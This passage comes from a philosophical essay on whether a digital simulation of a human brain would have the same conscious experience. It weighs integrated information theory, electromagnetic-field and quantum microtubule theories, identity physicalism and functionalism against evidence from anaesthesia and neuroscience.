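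IIT's supporters accept that such pairs exist. *What we are is more than what we do* treats them as a reason to think that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so no functional test could be enough to establish it. Marshall and colleagues would test the theory on healthy adults, whose consciousness is not in doubt, before extending it to harder cases. They also suggest that evolution has kept function and causal structure linked in humans. If so, human reports could be good evidence of consciousness even if the same words from an unfolded network would not be.

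That is a fair answer to the charge that IIT is untestable, but it doesn't help much with B. If function and causal structure always go together in people, experiments on people can't show which of them experience depends on, and in B the two don't go together. Kanai and Ma's interventions would distinguish the two networks, but only by confirming that they are built differently. We would still need a theory to determine whether the difference matters to experience.

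### Simple grids

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that IIT attributes experience to the wrong things. A big enough flat grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, would score higher than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call thinking. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi accepted this and added that a single line of gates would not be conscious. Aaronson credits him with courage but thinks such a result should make us re-examine the reasons for believing the theory.

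Tononi and his colleagues can reply that intuitions about grids are weak evidence, since nobody has experienced being one. They also use grid-like connections in the cortex to explain why space feels extended. Still, the claim that a grid has an extremely large experience of something like empty space is hard to accept on the basis of five properties found by introspection.

The grid is the opposite of B, with a high score and no intelligence. If the grid feels nothing, a high score isn't enough for experience, but it could still be necessary, and in that case B would still have no experience. The objection weakens the case that B has no experience mainly indirectly, by making the measure less credible.

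### Whether the parts are the right parts

Kanai and Ma share IIT's aim of finding the structure that belongs to a system itself. They object that Findlay and colleagues begin by classifying the machine from outside, as a digital computer, and taking its hardware elements as the units. A more natural unit might combine many elements, for example as a weighted sum of hardware variables, and IIT's own calculation could be applied to such units.

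The analysis of coarser grains partly answers this, since it included larger units. But it also required each unit to be internally integrated. A simulated neuron is unlikely to meet this requirement, because its numbers sit in scattered memory cells that interact only through the processor. The conclusion about B therefore depends heavily on the requirement. Albantakis and colleagues defend it by arguing that a whole can't have more reality than its parts supply. A functionalist will reply that the scattered cells and the processor supply real causes, as interventions on B would show.

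Kanai and Ma also question the exclusion rule, though they don't claim it is false. They suggest that a system might have experience at more than one grain at once. B could then have an experience at the grain of its simulated neurons, whatever happened among the transistors. The argument for the rule does look weak here. Each of my experiences may have definite contents, but it doesn't follow that two overlapping sets of parts can't each have a definite experience. Dropping exclusion wouldn't be enough to give B an experience, however. B would also need different units, because at the finest grain the whole computer scores zero and so fails the integration requirement before exclusion applies.

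### Evidence from human brains

The best evidence for IIT comes from people who lose and regain consciousness. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record how the electrical response spreads. Marshall and colleagues report that an index of the response's complexity reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious people, whether the cause is anaesthesia, sleep or brain injury. IIT had predicted this. The index isn't φₛ, which nobody can compute for a brain, and Marshall and colleagues concede that the easier substitutes for φₛ can't reliably test the theory.

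In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a more direct test of IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that experience depends on broadcasting information across the brain. The results challenged both theories. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as people saw an image, as IIT predicted, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronization it predicted between areas there. Another collaboration, INTREPID, tests IIT against predictive processing. IIT also implies that silent neurons contribute to experience if they are able to fire, but not if they have been disabled. Confirming this would strongly support IIT and would suggest that experience depends partly on what a system could do. The result could also fit a version of functionalism that takes into account how a system would have responded to inputs it never received.

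The cerebellum is the closest natural comparison to B. It has more neurons than the cortex and does complicated computing, yet people without one can still be conscious. IIT's supporters attribute this to its wiring, which is modular and mostly feed-forward, rather like a computer's. But the cerebellum also computes different things from the cortex, so a functionalist can attribute it to that difference instead. To favour IIT over functionalism, researchers would need to compare two systems that compute the same thing with different wiring, but these would give identical reports, so the reports could not show whether their experiences differed.

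## What brain chemistry, electric fields and quantum effects might add

Identical reports also make it hard to tell whether experience depends on other things that a brain has and a computer lacks. Neurons sit in a changing mixture of chemicals and produce electric fields, and some researchers think they use quantum effects. Any of these could matter to experience *through its effects*, by changing which neurons fire and when. It could also *contribute directly*, so that replacing it with something that had all the same effects would still change the experience.

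A simple setting in B's program can stand in for dopamine. If dopamine matters to experience only through its effects, B loses nothing. But if dopamine itself contributes to experience, A's pleasure at a joke contains something that B's lacks, even though both laugh at the same moment.

To test whether a feature contributes directly to experience, an experimenter would have to alter it and ask people what they notice. If they report something new, the change has affected the neurons that control speech, and its effects may be the whole explanation. If every effect stays the same, so will the reports, as with Moravec's button. Experiments can still show whether a feature has effects. This matters because B must include those effects to be functionally equivalent to A, and because some theories of experience are wrong if those effects don't exist.

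### Drugs that change experience

As evidence that chemistry matters, Özkural points out that anaesthetics and psychedelic drugs change experience. He asks whether they do so by altering the brain's computation, or whether the chemical interactions are themselves part of the experience.

Isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, is one of the better-studied cases. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) summarize its effects on the brain in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. It strengthens the response of GABA receptors, which inhibit neurons, and studies of mice with altered GABA receptors indicate that this helps to make the animals unconscious. It also activates neurons in the hypothalamus that promote sleep, and it weakens signals between neurons, apparently by acting on a protein called syntaxin 1A and on mitochondria, which supply cells with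 energy. Researchers can time how long isoflurane takes to make a rat unconscious. The standard sign is loss of the righting reflex, which means that the rat no longer turns over when someone lays it on its back.

All of this fits either answer to Özkural's question. Isoflurane may stop experience because it quietens and disconnects the neurons whose activity experience depends on, or because it disturbs chemical processes that are part of experience itself. The gas changes neural activity by changing the chemistry, so nobody can give an animal one change without the other. A programmer could give B a simulated dose by strengthening the inhibition among its neurons, and B's equations would make it fall silent when A did, whether or not B had felt anything beforehand.

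In 1998 the psychiatrist Franz Vollenweider and his colleagues found that psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, had little of its usual effect on volunteers' minds if they had first taken ketanserin, which blocks one type of serotonin receptor. The psychedelic molecules still reached the brain, so their presence alone doesn't seem to affect experience, at least not in a way people can report. They have to act on the receptor, which changes how neurons respond. Someone who believes that chemistry contributes directly to experience can say that the action on the receptor is what matters, but that is hard to distinguish from the view that only the resulting change in the neurons matters.

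The drug evidence is therefore a good reason to simulate the brain's chemistry, at roughly the molecular level Özkural recommends, but it gives hardly any reason to think that a simulation with the right chemical effects would still leave something out.

### Experience as an electromagnetic field

When ions move in and out of neurons, they create electric and magnetic fields, which spread through the surrounding tissue and overlap. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records part of the combined field from the scalp. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, argues that experience consists of this field. His argument runs roughly as follows:

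1. A conscious scene is a unified whole, so whatever carries it must hold its information together at one moment.
2. Logic gates combine information only over time. By the time an AND gate produces its output, its two inputs may have changed. A computer may announce that it has recognized a photograph of Jennifer Aniston while its first gates are already working on the next picture.
3. Chains of neurons also combine information only over time.
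4. The strength of a field at any point depends on all the charges around it, so a field does hold information together at one moment. Only a field could therefore carry a unified experience.

McFadden also thinks the field affects which neurons fire. A neuron's membrane contains thousands of channels that respond to voltage, so even a weak field can trigger a neuron that is already close to firing. He thinks we experience this influence as free will. The field is strong enough to have much influence only when many neurons fire together, so he expects experience to accompany synchronized firing.

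A conventional computer processes information in its gates, not its field, and McFadden predicts that no such machine will ever be conscious, however fast or complex it becomes. B could calculate the strength of A's field at every point in A's head. But B would store the results as numbers, and the computer would contain no field of that shape.

The argument about unity has a gap, because reading information from one point in a field takes time, just as it does with a logic gate. McFadden compares the brain's field to a Wi-Fi signal, which carries a whole film to a phone anywhere in the room. But the phone gets the film by recording how the field at one place changes over time. At a single instant, the electric field at a point is just three numbers, one for its strength along each dimension of space, and countless arrangements of charge would produce the same three. McFadden could answer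 that the field as a whole holds the information together. But then the information is spread over many places, as it is among neurons, and he needs a further reason to count the field as one thing and the neurons as many. Changes in a field also take time to travel, though very little, and Özkural infers from the speed of light that no brain can work as a truly unified entity.

McFadden relies largely on evidence about synchrony, or neurons firing in step. In one experiment, monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared from view. In two early visual areas, slow rhythms in the local electric field tracked whether the monkey perceived the dot, but the firing of neurons did not. The rhythms presumably come from neurons firing in step. McFadden says that a neuron delivers the same information whether or not it fires in step with others, so he sees no obvious reason why synchrony should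 go with experience unless the field matters.

Ordinary neural signalling offers a reason, though. Suppose the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron from earlier, with a threshold 15 millivolts above its resting voltage and a τ of 20 milliseconds, receives spikes that each raise its voltage by 9 millivolts. Two spikes that arrive together raise it by 18, and the neuron fires. If they arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the first 9 millivolts have shrunk to about 3.3 when the second spike comes, so the voltage reaches only 12.3 and the neuron doesn't fire. Synchronized neurons therefore have more influence on the cells they connect to, even if a field plays no part. McFadden knows that neurons can detect coincidences but doubts that conscious processing needs this more than unconscious processing does. He may be right, but his doubt doesn't show that the field is needed. He also lists many other things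 in the brain that vary with what people report, including the movement of ions, the release of neurotransmitters and the flow of blood, so a correlation with reports doesn't by itself single out the field.

McFadden denies that a toaster's field is conscious, because the field is too simple and cannot communicate. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* (2023) argues that his theory still seems to entail a form of panpsychism, since it treats information as conscious at every level and limits only the richer, unified kind of consciousness to brains. If so, the field around B's processor would have some scattered experience. That experience would have little to do with A's, because the field's shape would depend on how the chip moves data.

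### Experiments on fields and vision

In ephaptic coupling, a neuron's electric field influences its neighbours without a synapse. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) describes how evidence for it has built up. In slices of cortex, fields as weak as 0.5 volts per metre can alter network activity. Other experiments found that fields about as strong as those the brain produces can coordinate the spikes of individual neurons, especially when the field changes slowly. In 2019, researchers cut right through brain tissue and found that slow waves of activity still crossed gaps of up to 400 micrometres, where no synapse could have carried them.

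Hunt and MacIver, who advocate field theories, present this last experiment as definitive evidence that fields transmit information. It does show that fields can pass on activity, but a slow wave in a cut slice is much simpler than the contents of a visual scene. McFadden himself estimates that a single neuron's field affects only the tissue within about 80 micrometres, which contains some 200 neurons, so a signal can travel far only if groups of synchronized neurons relay it.

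In the 1950s, two laboratories tested in living animals whether vision depends on larger patterns of current. The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had proposed that when an animal sees a shape, currents flow through its cortex in a corresponding pattern. In 1951 Karl Lashley and his colleagues put gold foil strips and pins into the visual cortex of monkeys. Gold conducts electricity far better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited any such currents. The monkeys' vision showed no disruption, and Lashley concluded that the currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

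Roger Sperry and his colleagues published two further experiments in 1955, on cats trained to tell similar shapes apart. In one, they sliced the visual cortex in many places and implanted wires of tantalum, another conductor. In the other, they inserted plates of mica, which blocks currents instead of diverting them. The cats could still recognize the shapes with little loss. The results are more convincing because Lashley and Sperry held opposite views of the brain. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, Sperry believed that behaviour depends on precise connections between particular neurons, while Lashley thought one could cut out the cortex, turn it round and reconnect it at random without much effect.

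MacIver has since replied to Lashley that the brain's fields run throughout the tissue, so metal at the surface could not have removed them. This is a reasonable point about the foil, but it is less convincing about the pins, and less still about Sperry's wires and plates, which ran down into the cortex. Even so, these implants would have left the fields between neighbouring cells mostly intact. The animal experiments make it unlikely that vision depends on large, smooth patterns of current across the cortex, but they do not rule out local influences like those in the slices.

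All these experiments measured what the animals could do, which is a fair test of McFadden's theory because he thinks the field changes behaviour. They would not test a theory in which the field is the experience but does not influence action. If such a theory were true, an animal with a distorted field could see something bizarre and still choose the right shape.

A program can include whatever influence electric fields have on neurons. Hunt and MacIver mention a platform, ELFENN, that adds ephaptic coupling to models of spiking neurons. Fields may therefore make an accurate simulation harder, but B could still be functionally equivalent to A.

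### A chip that copies only the spikes

Özkural believes that B would probably have a new kind of experience. But if "the electromagnetic field is the body of experience", he writes, a prosthesis that accurately duplicated neurons' spike trains (the sequences of pulses they send along their fibres) could in principle recreate the experience perfectly.

This does not follow, because the timing of the spikes doesn't determine the field. A current that flows from one end of a neuron to the other makes it a dipole, a pair of opposite electrical poles a small distance apart. At a distance *r* from a small dipole in uniform tissue, the voltage is

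*V* = *p* · cos θ / (4πσ · *r*²)

Here *p* is the strength of the current times the distance it travels, θ is the angle between the dipole and the direction of the measuring point, and σ is how well the tissue conducts. If two neurons lie side by side, point the same way and fire together, their voltages add up and the field is twice as strong as one neuron's. If one of them is turned around, the voltages cancel and almost no field remains, even though the spike trains are the same as before.

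A chip's electric field differs from a neuron's in more than direction. The chip's currents run through tiny wires, usually with the return path close by, so most of the field cancels. The replaced neuron also produced part of its field at its synapses, but in Chalmers's version of the operation, neighbouring chips exchange digital signals instead of neurotransmitters. Özkural gives a better description of what a prosthesis would have to copy elsewhere in his paper, where he says that if fields are crucial, the "topology, amplitude, timing" of the electrical signals may all be relevant. Each chip would need electrodes that drove the right currents through the right places.

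In a partly replaced brain, the missing field would make the remaining neurons fire slightly differently. The surgeons could correct for this by having the chips calculate what the field would have done and adjust their signals to match. A would then behave normally with much of the original field gone. A functionalist will say nothing has changed, but on McFadden's theory the experience has disappeared along with the field.

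McFadden would rather build hardware that uses fields. He describes a group at the University of Sussex that evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip by repeatedly selecting the versions that best distinguished two musical tones. After 5,000 generations, the chip did this well. Some of its components weren't connected by wire to the input or output, but the chip worked worse without them. McFadden takes this as a sign that the components were interacting through fields, and as a possible route to an artificial conscious mind. Ordinary computers don't work this way, because their designers try to keep stray fields from affecting the result. So even if a spike-copying prosthesis preserved the field, that would help the case for experience in the patient with a silicon brain, but not in B.

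### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff look for experience inside the neuron. Their theory, orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, concerns microtubules, the tubes of protein that stiffen cells and act as tracks for carrying materials around. It can be put in four steps:

1. Each microtubule consists of many copies of a protein called tubulin. A tubulin can enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two different arrangements of the protein.
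2. Many tubulins share one coherent quantum state, and ordinary signals in the neuron influence, or "orchestrate", how it develops.
3. The superposition ends by itself after a time of about τ = ħ / *E*. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *E* is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Large superpositions therefore end sooner than small ones. One that lasts 25 milliseconds, to fit a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, needs an *E* of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.
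4. Each such ending, or "objective reduction", is a moment of experience and influences whether the neuron fires. Its outcome is neither random nor something that a computer could calculate.

The last claim comes from Penrose's older argument about mathematics. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the argument begins with Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But people can often see that such a system is consistent, so Penrose infers that human understanding goes beyond what any formal system or computer can do.

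To reach that conclusion, though, a mathematician would have to see that the system describing their own reasoning is consistent. Nobody knows what that system is, and people are often inconsistent. If it were written out in full, it would probably be far too complicated for anyone to tell whether it was consistent. A computer could also recognize the consistency of many systems weaker than itself. The argument gives little reason to look for physics that computers can't calculate, but microtubules could still have important quantum states even if the argument fails.

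### How long coherence could last

Quantum coherence is hard to maintain in a warm, wet, crowded brain because collisions and electrical forces from the surroundings destroy it. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would lose its coherence in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural events take milliseconds, about ten billion times longer, so the superposition would be gone before it could affect them.

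Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. According to Khan and colleagues, he assumed that its two versions lay tens of nanometres apart, but the theory requires a separation of only femtometres, about the size of an atomic nucleus. Coherence lasts longer when the two versions are closer together, because they affect their surroundings more similarly. With this correction and others, the three estimated that coherence would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

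Khan and colleagues treat the matter as settled in favour of the reply. The reply seems a fair correction if Tegmark misdescribed the theory, but even 10⁻⁴ seconds is 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond event. Hagan and colleagues suggested that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules might protect coherence for longer. Both sides calculated from models, and neither had measured coherence in a living neuron.

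Özkural argues that we can't rule out quantum coherence in the brain, because experiments suggest that it plays a key role in photosynthesis. He cites work from 2011 in which physicists fired very short laser pulses at the proteins that carry light energy in photosynthetic bacteria. The returning signals oscillated for a surprisingly long time. Many physicists took the oscillations for long-lived coherence between the electronic states of different pigments, which might help energy move through the protein.

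Later work has undercut this interpretation. In 2017 Hong-Guang Duan and his colleagues repeated the measurements on one of these proteins at ordinary temperatures and found that electronic coherence disappears within about 60 femtoseconds (6 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds). They concluded that photosynthesis does not rely on long-lived electronic coherence. *Quantum Biology Revisited*, a 2020 review by Jianshu Cao and colleagues, attributes the longer oscillations mostly to vibrations of the molecules. Describing how a pigment absorbs light requires quantum mechanics, but so does describing almost everything in chemistry. Photosynthesis is no longer a good precedent for living things sustaining quantum states in order to use them. Özkural also writes that there doesn't seem to be any evidence that coherence plays a role in the nervous system, and his argument would have been sounder if it had relied only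 on that point.

### Microtubules and anaesthesia

If experience depends on quantum states in microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disturbing those states. Khan and colleagues tested whether microtubules play any role in anaesthesia. They gave eight male rats epothilone B, a cancer drug that enters the brain and stabilizes microtubules. Before and after the injection, they repeatedly put the rats in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex. The researchers timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

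After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight took longer than before. Khan and colleagues conclude that isoflurane causes unconsciousness at least partly by binding to microtubules.

The weak point is the order of the sessions. Every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, and animals can become tolerant to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated from their own data that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds, but other figures in their paper suggest that it might explain more:

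- Four other rats, which never received the drug, also took 69 seconds longer late in a series of sessions than at the start, though that series lasted about 70 days.
- After a break of 41 days, the times of these undrugged rats rose by 4.5 seconds a day. At that rate, the 16 days that Khan and colleagues allow for would add 72 seconds.
- When Khan and colleagues left out eight unusual sessions, the effect of the drug fell to somewhere between 13 and 43 seconds.

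In their favour, they also compared pairs of sessions exactly two days apart and found no significant sign of tolerance. A second group of rats that received only dummy injections on the same schedule would have given a much clearer answer.

Other laboratories have also studied this question. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026) says that a later study broadly replicated the result with different drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the same laboratory as the rat study, reports that a study in mice confirmed that such drugs interact with isoflurane. So it is reasonable to think that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia.

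This evidence falls well short of showing that experience depends on quantum effects. Microtubules carry materials to synapses, and Khan and colleagues concede that an anaesthetic might interfere with this transport, weaken the synapses and so reduce neural activity. They point out that quantum theories predicted a role for microtubules, whereas other theories merely allow for one. That prediction gives the quantum theories some support, though not much, because the result would be the same if microtubules mattered only for transport.

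Experiments on microtubules outside the body have come closer to supporting the quantum claim. A 2024 study shone ultraviolet light on networks of tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, and found evidence of superradiance, in which many molecules emit light collectively. The effect occurred at room temperature and grew stronger as the microtubules formed larger structures. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes another experiment, in which energy absorbed from light moved about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule. It moved only 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate in the solution, and 5.8 with isoflurane.

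These experiments indicate that energy in microtubules can behave in a quantum way and that anaesthetics affect this behaviour. But the energy typically travelled less than the length of a single tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres, while Orch OR requires a coherent state across a great many units. Neither experiment showed that the effect changes what a neuron does.

*Quantum theories of consciousness* proposes a stricter test. An anaesthetic's strength closely follows how well it dissolves in oil (the Meyer–Overton correlation). If anaesthetics work by damping quantum effects in microtubules, stronger anaesthetics and larger doses should damp them more. So far, only computer models have shown a correlation between an anaesthetic's strength and this damping. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) argues for tubulin partly on the ground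 that decades of receptor research have produced no unified explanation of anaesthesia. But there may be no unified explanation, since isoflurane acts on several targets that each help to quieten the brain.

The most surprising result that Khan and colleagues mention is that xenon, an anaesthetic gas, was less effective in mice when its nuclei had spin than when they did not. Nuclear spin is a quantum property that normally makes no difference to chemistry. If the result holds up, a quantum property influences whether an animal is conscious. A programmer could still represent this effect in B by making simulated xenon with spin a slightly weaker anaesthetic.

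### What a digital computer could and couldn't simulate

An ordinary computer can simulate quantum effects, but slowly. To describe *n* qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, it needs up to 2ⁿ numbers. That is about 10¹⁵ numbers for fifty qubits and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for three hundred, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If A's brain relied on large coherent states, no digital machine could run B in practice. In principle one still could, and B would eventually do whatever A does. As with dopamine or the field, someone could then ask whether the coherence itself had contributed anything to A's experience beyond its effects. Özkural adds that if the brain is a quantum computer, engineers could run the upload on an artificial one, whose states might closely resemble the original's.

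If Penrose is right that the outcomes in A's neurons are non-computable, no program can reliably produce them, even with unlimited time and memory or on a quantum computer. B would then not be functionally equivalent to A, and the question of whether it felt the same would hardly arise. But this would be difficult to establish. Some program can reproduce any finite record of behaviour, if only by listing it, so no amount of watching A could prove that its choices had a non-computable source.

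In their classification of objections to digital consciousness, Campero and colleagues treat Penrose's argument from mathematics separately from the claim that experience involves quantum computation. Penrose's argument, if it works, rules out digital consciousness altogether. The quantum computation claim rules it out only if quantum computers don't count as digital, a question Campero and colleagues leave open.

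Özkural's third question was whether experience depends on unusual physics of this kind. His physicalist leaves it to future research. He suggests that certain quantum interactions may be necessary for experience, much as they are for superconductivity, and that scientists can test the idea. Physicists can confirm that a superconductor has no electrical resistance, then warm it until the quantum state breaks down and resistance returns. Researchers could similarly look for coherence in neurons and see how an animal behaves without it. But no instrument measures experience, so these tests would show what coherence does without showing whether experience requires it.

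Özkural's panexperientialist says that experience doesn't necessarily depend on special physics such as quantum coherence, and can go further and deny that it does. If experience is present in every physical system, it can't depend on physics that few systems have. Even if the brain turns out to be full of quantum coherence, the panexperientialist can reply that coherence is everywhere else too.

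This follows directly from the theory, but it settles only whether experience as such needs special physics. The particular quality of some of A's experiences could still depend on quantum states in the brain, just as a panexperientialist might think it depends on dopamine. Özkural considers it "quite likely" that an upload would need quantum interactions for its experience to have the same quality as a human's. So a panexperientialist could be sure that B feels something but not know, until the physics is settled, whether B's experience of red could be the same as A's.

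## Physicalist answers

On the podcast Mindscape, Ned Block calls himself a physicalist and David Chalmers "basically a dualist". Yet Chalmers is the one who expects a silicon system with A's organization to see the same red as A, while Block thinks it may well see nothing. Physicalism seems to leave room for both predictions, but Özkural argues that a strict physicalist has to expect B's experience to differ from A's.

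### Özkural's identity argument

His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Every mental state is identical to some physical state.
2. B's physical states differ greatly from A's.
3. If a large physical difference could leave the mind unchanged, mental states would not be identical to physical states, and dualism would be true.
4. So B's mental states, including its experiences, differ from A's.

Özkural applies the same reasoning to differences between computers. He suggests that B's experience might change if the hardware had shorter communication delays, or if a three-dimensional computer design were squeezed onto a flat chip. If so, moving B to another machine in the middle of a sentence might change how the sentence felt to B, even though the program was the same.

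The mistake is in step 3. Token identity identifies each mental event with one physical event. When A and B look at a tomato, A's seeing is an event in a brain and B's, if B sees anything, is an event in a computer. These are two separate events, but they could still feel the same, just as a hardback and a paperback of a novel contain the same story.

Özkural needs every large physical difference to bring a mental one, and physicalists have no general reason to think that it does. Supervenience doesn't provide one, because it allows physical differences without mental ones, as in Lewis's example of pictures made of dots. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) makes the similar point that a simulated biological process may differ physically from a living one and still perform a similar function.

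Özkural allows exceptions. He doesn't think the workings of mitochondria or DNA are part of experience, because they take no direct part in thinking. Similarly, nobody counts a computer's power supply as part of its computation. If surgeons gave A's neurons slightly different mitochondria, A would change physically but not mentally, and nobody would call that dualism. Özkural could answer that mitochondrial states were never among the states that are identical to experience. That seems fair, but it means we must find out which of A's physical states *are* the experience before we can say whether B has them, and knowing that chips differ from brains isn't enough to tell us.

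### Type identity and the case of pain

In discussing what the living medium contributes, Özkural describes a stronger physicalism, on which every mental property, as well as every mental event, is exactly physical. This amounts to type identity, and it repairs the argument. If feeling pain *is* having a certain physical property *K*, then anything that lacks *K* feels no pain, even if it behaves as though it does.

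The repaired argument still shows only that B lacks A's kind of pain, not that B feels something else instead. Özkural bases that further claim on his panexperientialism, according to which experience needs no special conditions. A physicalist who doesn't share this view has to leave open whether B has a different experience or none.

The argument also depends on what *K* is. Suppose A touches a hot pan, and B receives the corresponding signals from a simulated hand.

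*K* might be a pattern of firing, in which certain neurons fire and certain others follow 12 milliseconds later. The silicon brain that Chalmers's surgeons leave in A's skull could have this property if a chip's pulse counts as firing. In B, a number changes when a simulated neuron fires, and Kanai and Ma try to determine whether that counts with their account of realization. It also matters whether the 12 milliseconds are measured by the laboratory's clock or the simulation's. Izhikevich's program of 2005 took 50 days to simulate one second, 4.32 million times slower than real time, so a simulated gap of 12 milliseconds would last more than 14 hours in the laboratory. If *K* requires 12 milliseconds by the laboratory clock, B feels no such pain on that machine but might on a faster one running the same program.

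Or *K* might be chemical. When something burns the skin, nerve endings in the spinal cord release glutamate and a molecule called substance P, which bind to receptors on the next cells. B stores the concentrations of these molecules as numbers but contains none of the molecules, so it would not have A's pain. But chemical kinds can also be broad or narrow. If *K* includes the exact number of molecules at every synapse, A has never had the same pain twice. If *K* includes only "some molecule that excites the next cell", it is defined mostly by what the molecule does rather than by its chemistry.

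Finally, *K* might be a causal role, the property of being in a state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, worry and a wish for relief. B has that property if its program is accurate.

So the same B has A's pain, lacks it, or has it only on a fast computer, depending on how one defines the kinds. The idea of identity doesn't settle which definition is right, and observing A doesn't easily settle it either, because the firing, the chemistry and the role normally occur together in A's brain.

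### What the living medium contributes

Özkural's second question is how much the biological medium contributes to experience. His physicalist answers that it contributes to the extent that it influences computational states relevant to cognition. He expects the relevant influences to include physical details of both electrical and chemical signalling. He adds that low-level physical states must ultimately be part of experience, since the only alternative is dualism.

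This answer leaves open whether a substance such as dopamine contributes directly to A's pleasure or only through its influence on cognition.

Özkural's conclusion about texture requires dopamine to contribute directly. On that reading, it is hard to exclude mitochondria, since a neuron whose mitochondria fail soon stops firing, and that certainly influences cognition. Mitochondria may be even more closely connected to firing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels indicating that neurons fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. He also discusses the biochemist Nick Lane, who proposes that electromagnetic fields from mitochondria affect neural firing, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields. Lane's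 proposal is speculative, but it gives a central role in experience to mitochondria, which Özkural used as an obvious example of something that plays no part.

If only the influence counts, Özkural can leave out whatever B's equations already cover, and exempting mitochondria makes sense. But then his physicalist is almost a functionalist and no longer has the reason to expect a new texture of experience.

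### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that a state is pain if it has the causal role of pain. When the simulated hand touches the pan, B enters a state with that role, so on this view B's pain is as real as A's. If every role is the same in both, B feels the same pain as A. The same reasoning applies to their experience of the tomato's red.

Block has long argued that roles leave out how things feel. One of his examples is the inverted spectrum, the possibility that what you and I both call red looks to you the way green things look to me. On *Mindscape*, he describes what may be a real case, which the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin brought into the debate:

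- The retina has cone cells that respond mainly to long wavelengths and others that respond mainly to medium ones. They contain different pigments.
- One genetic variant puts the first pigment into both kinds of cone, and another variant puts the second pigment into both. People with either have trouble telling red from green.
- A person with both variants would have the two pigments swapped, and could tell the colours apart again.
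- If the wiring behind the cones is the same as in everybody else, that person's experiences of red and green should be reversed. They would still call tomatoes red and stop at red lights.

Block says one can calculate that such people exist, though nobody has identified one, and he admits the assumptions about wiring are untested. If he is right, a coarse role such as "the state that tomatoes cause and that makes people say 'red'" doesn't determine how red looks. But this doesn't show that B's experience differs from A's. The program copies A's cones and wiring along with A's talk about tomatoes, so if A's colours are reversed, the simulated wiring is reversed too. The case gives functionalists a good reason to describe roles in detail, and B can match A under a detailed description.

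#### A nation as a brain

In Block's best-known objection, which Pautz and Stoljar quote in their *Introduction* to a collection on his work, a billion people in China communicate by radio with one another and with an artificial body. Satellites display letters that show everyone which state the system is in. Each person follows one rule, such as "if the letter is G and this signal arrives, send that signal and change the letter to M". Block thinks the system could be functionally equivalent to you for an hour, but he finds "prima facie doubt" that it would have any experiences beyond those of the people in it.

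As described, the nation is too small to have a brain's organization. If each person handles one combination of a state and a signal, a billion people can handle at most a billion combinations. A group of *n* cells that are each on or off has 2ⁿ possible states, and 2³⁰ is a little over a billion. So the population of China could keep track of about thirty cells, a tenth of the neurons in a roundworm. A functionalist who thinks that experience depends on the organization of neurons can agree that this nation feels nothing.

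Block could change the example and give each person the job of one neuron. That would take 86 billion people, more than ten times the world's population, but we would still doubt that the crowd had experiences, and the functionalist could no longer object that it had too few people. The functionalist can still reply that this doubt is weak evidence. Nobody who saw 86 billion cells exchanging chemicals would guess that together they could find something funny. Block assigns his undergraduates a comic story in which machines from space discover human beings and can't believe that meat can think. The machines are wrong, and their only reason is that meat seems the wrong sort of thing, but our doubt about the crowd isn't much better informed.

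This reply only removes an objection. To show that the crowd feels anything, functionalists need a positive argument, such as the one from fading qualia.

#### Functionalists who require more than a digital program

A functionalist can also deny that B has the right roles. Alan Turing's standard definition of computation covers procedures that apply fixed rules to a finite set of symbols, where the order of the steps matters but not their duration. Seth points out that the brain also has continuous electromagnetic fields, freely diffusing chemicals and finely timed signals, which a digital computer can only approximate. Someone who thinks experience depends on what these things *do* is still a functionalist, though not a computational one.

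The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds a similar view. He thinks that neurons compute in their own way, using signals that are partly continuous and partly discrete. In *Consciousness, Computation, and Cognition*, he describes conscious states as partly functional, in a non-computational way, and partly qualitative. The qualitative part could include something like Özkural's texture.

Analogue machines show how a function can depend on the material that performs it. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, so a warped one gives wrong answers. Seth describes chips that the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved by repeated selection, as in the experiment McFadden cites. Some worked only near the room temperature at which they had evolved. Thompson tried to fix this by evolving others in fridges set to different temperatures.

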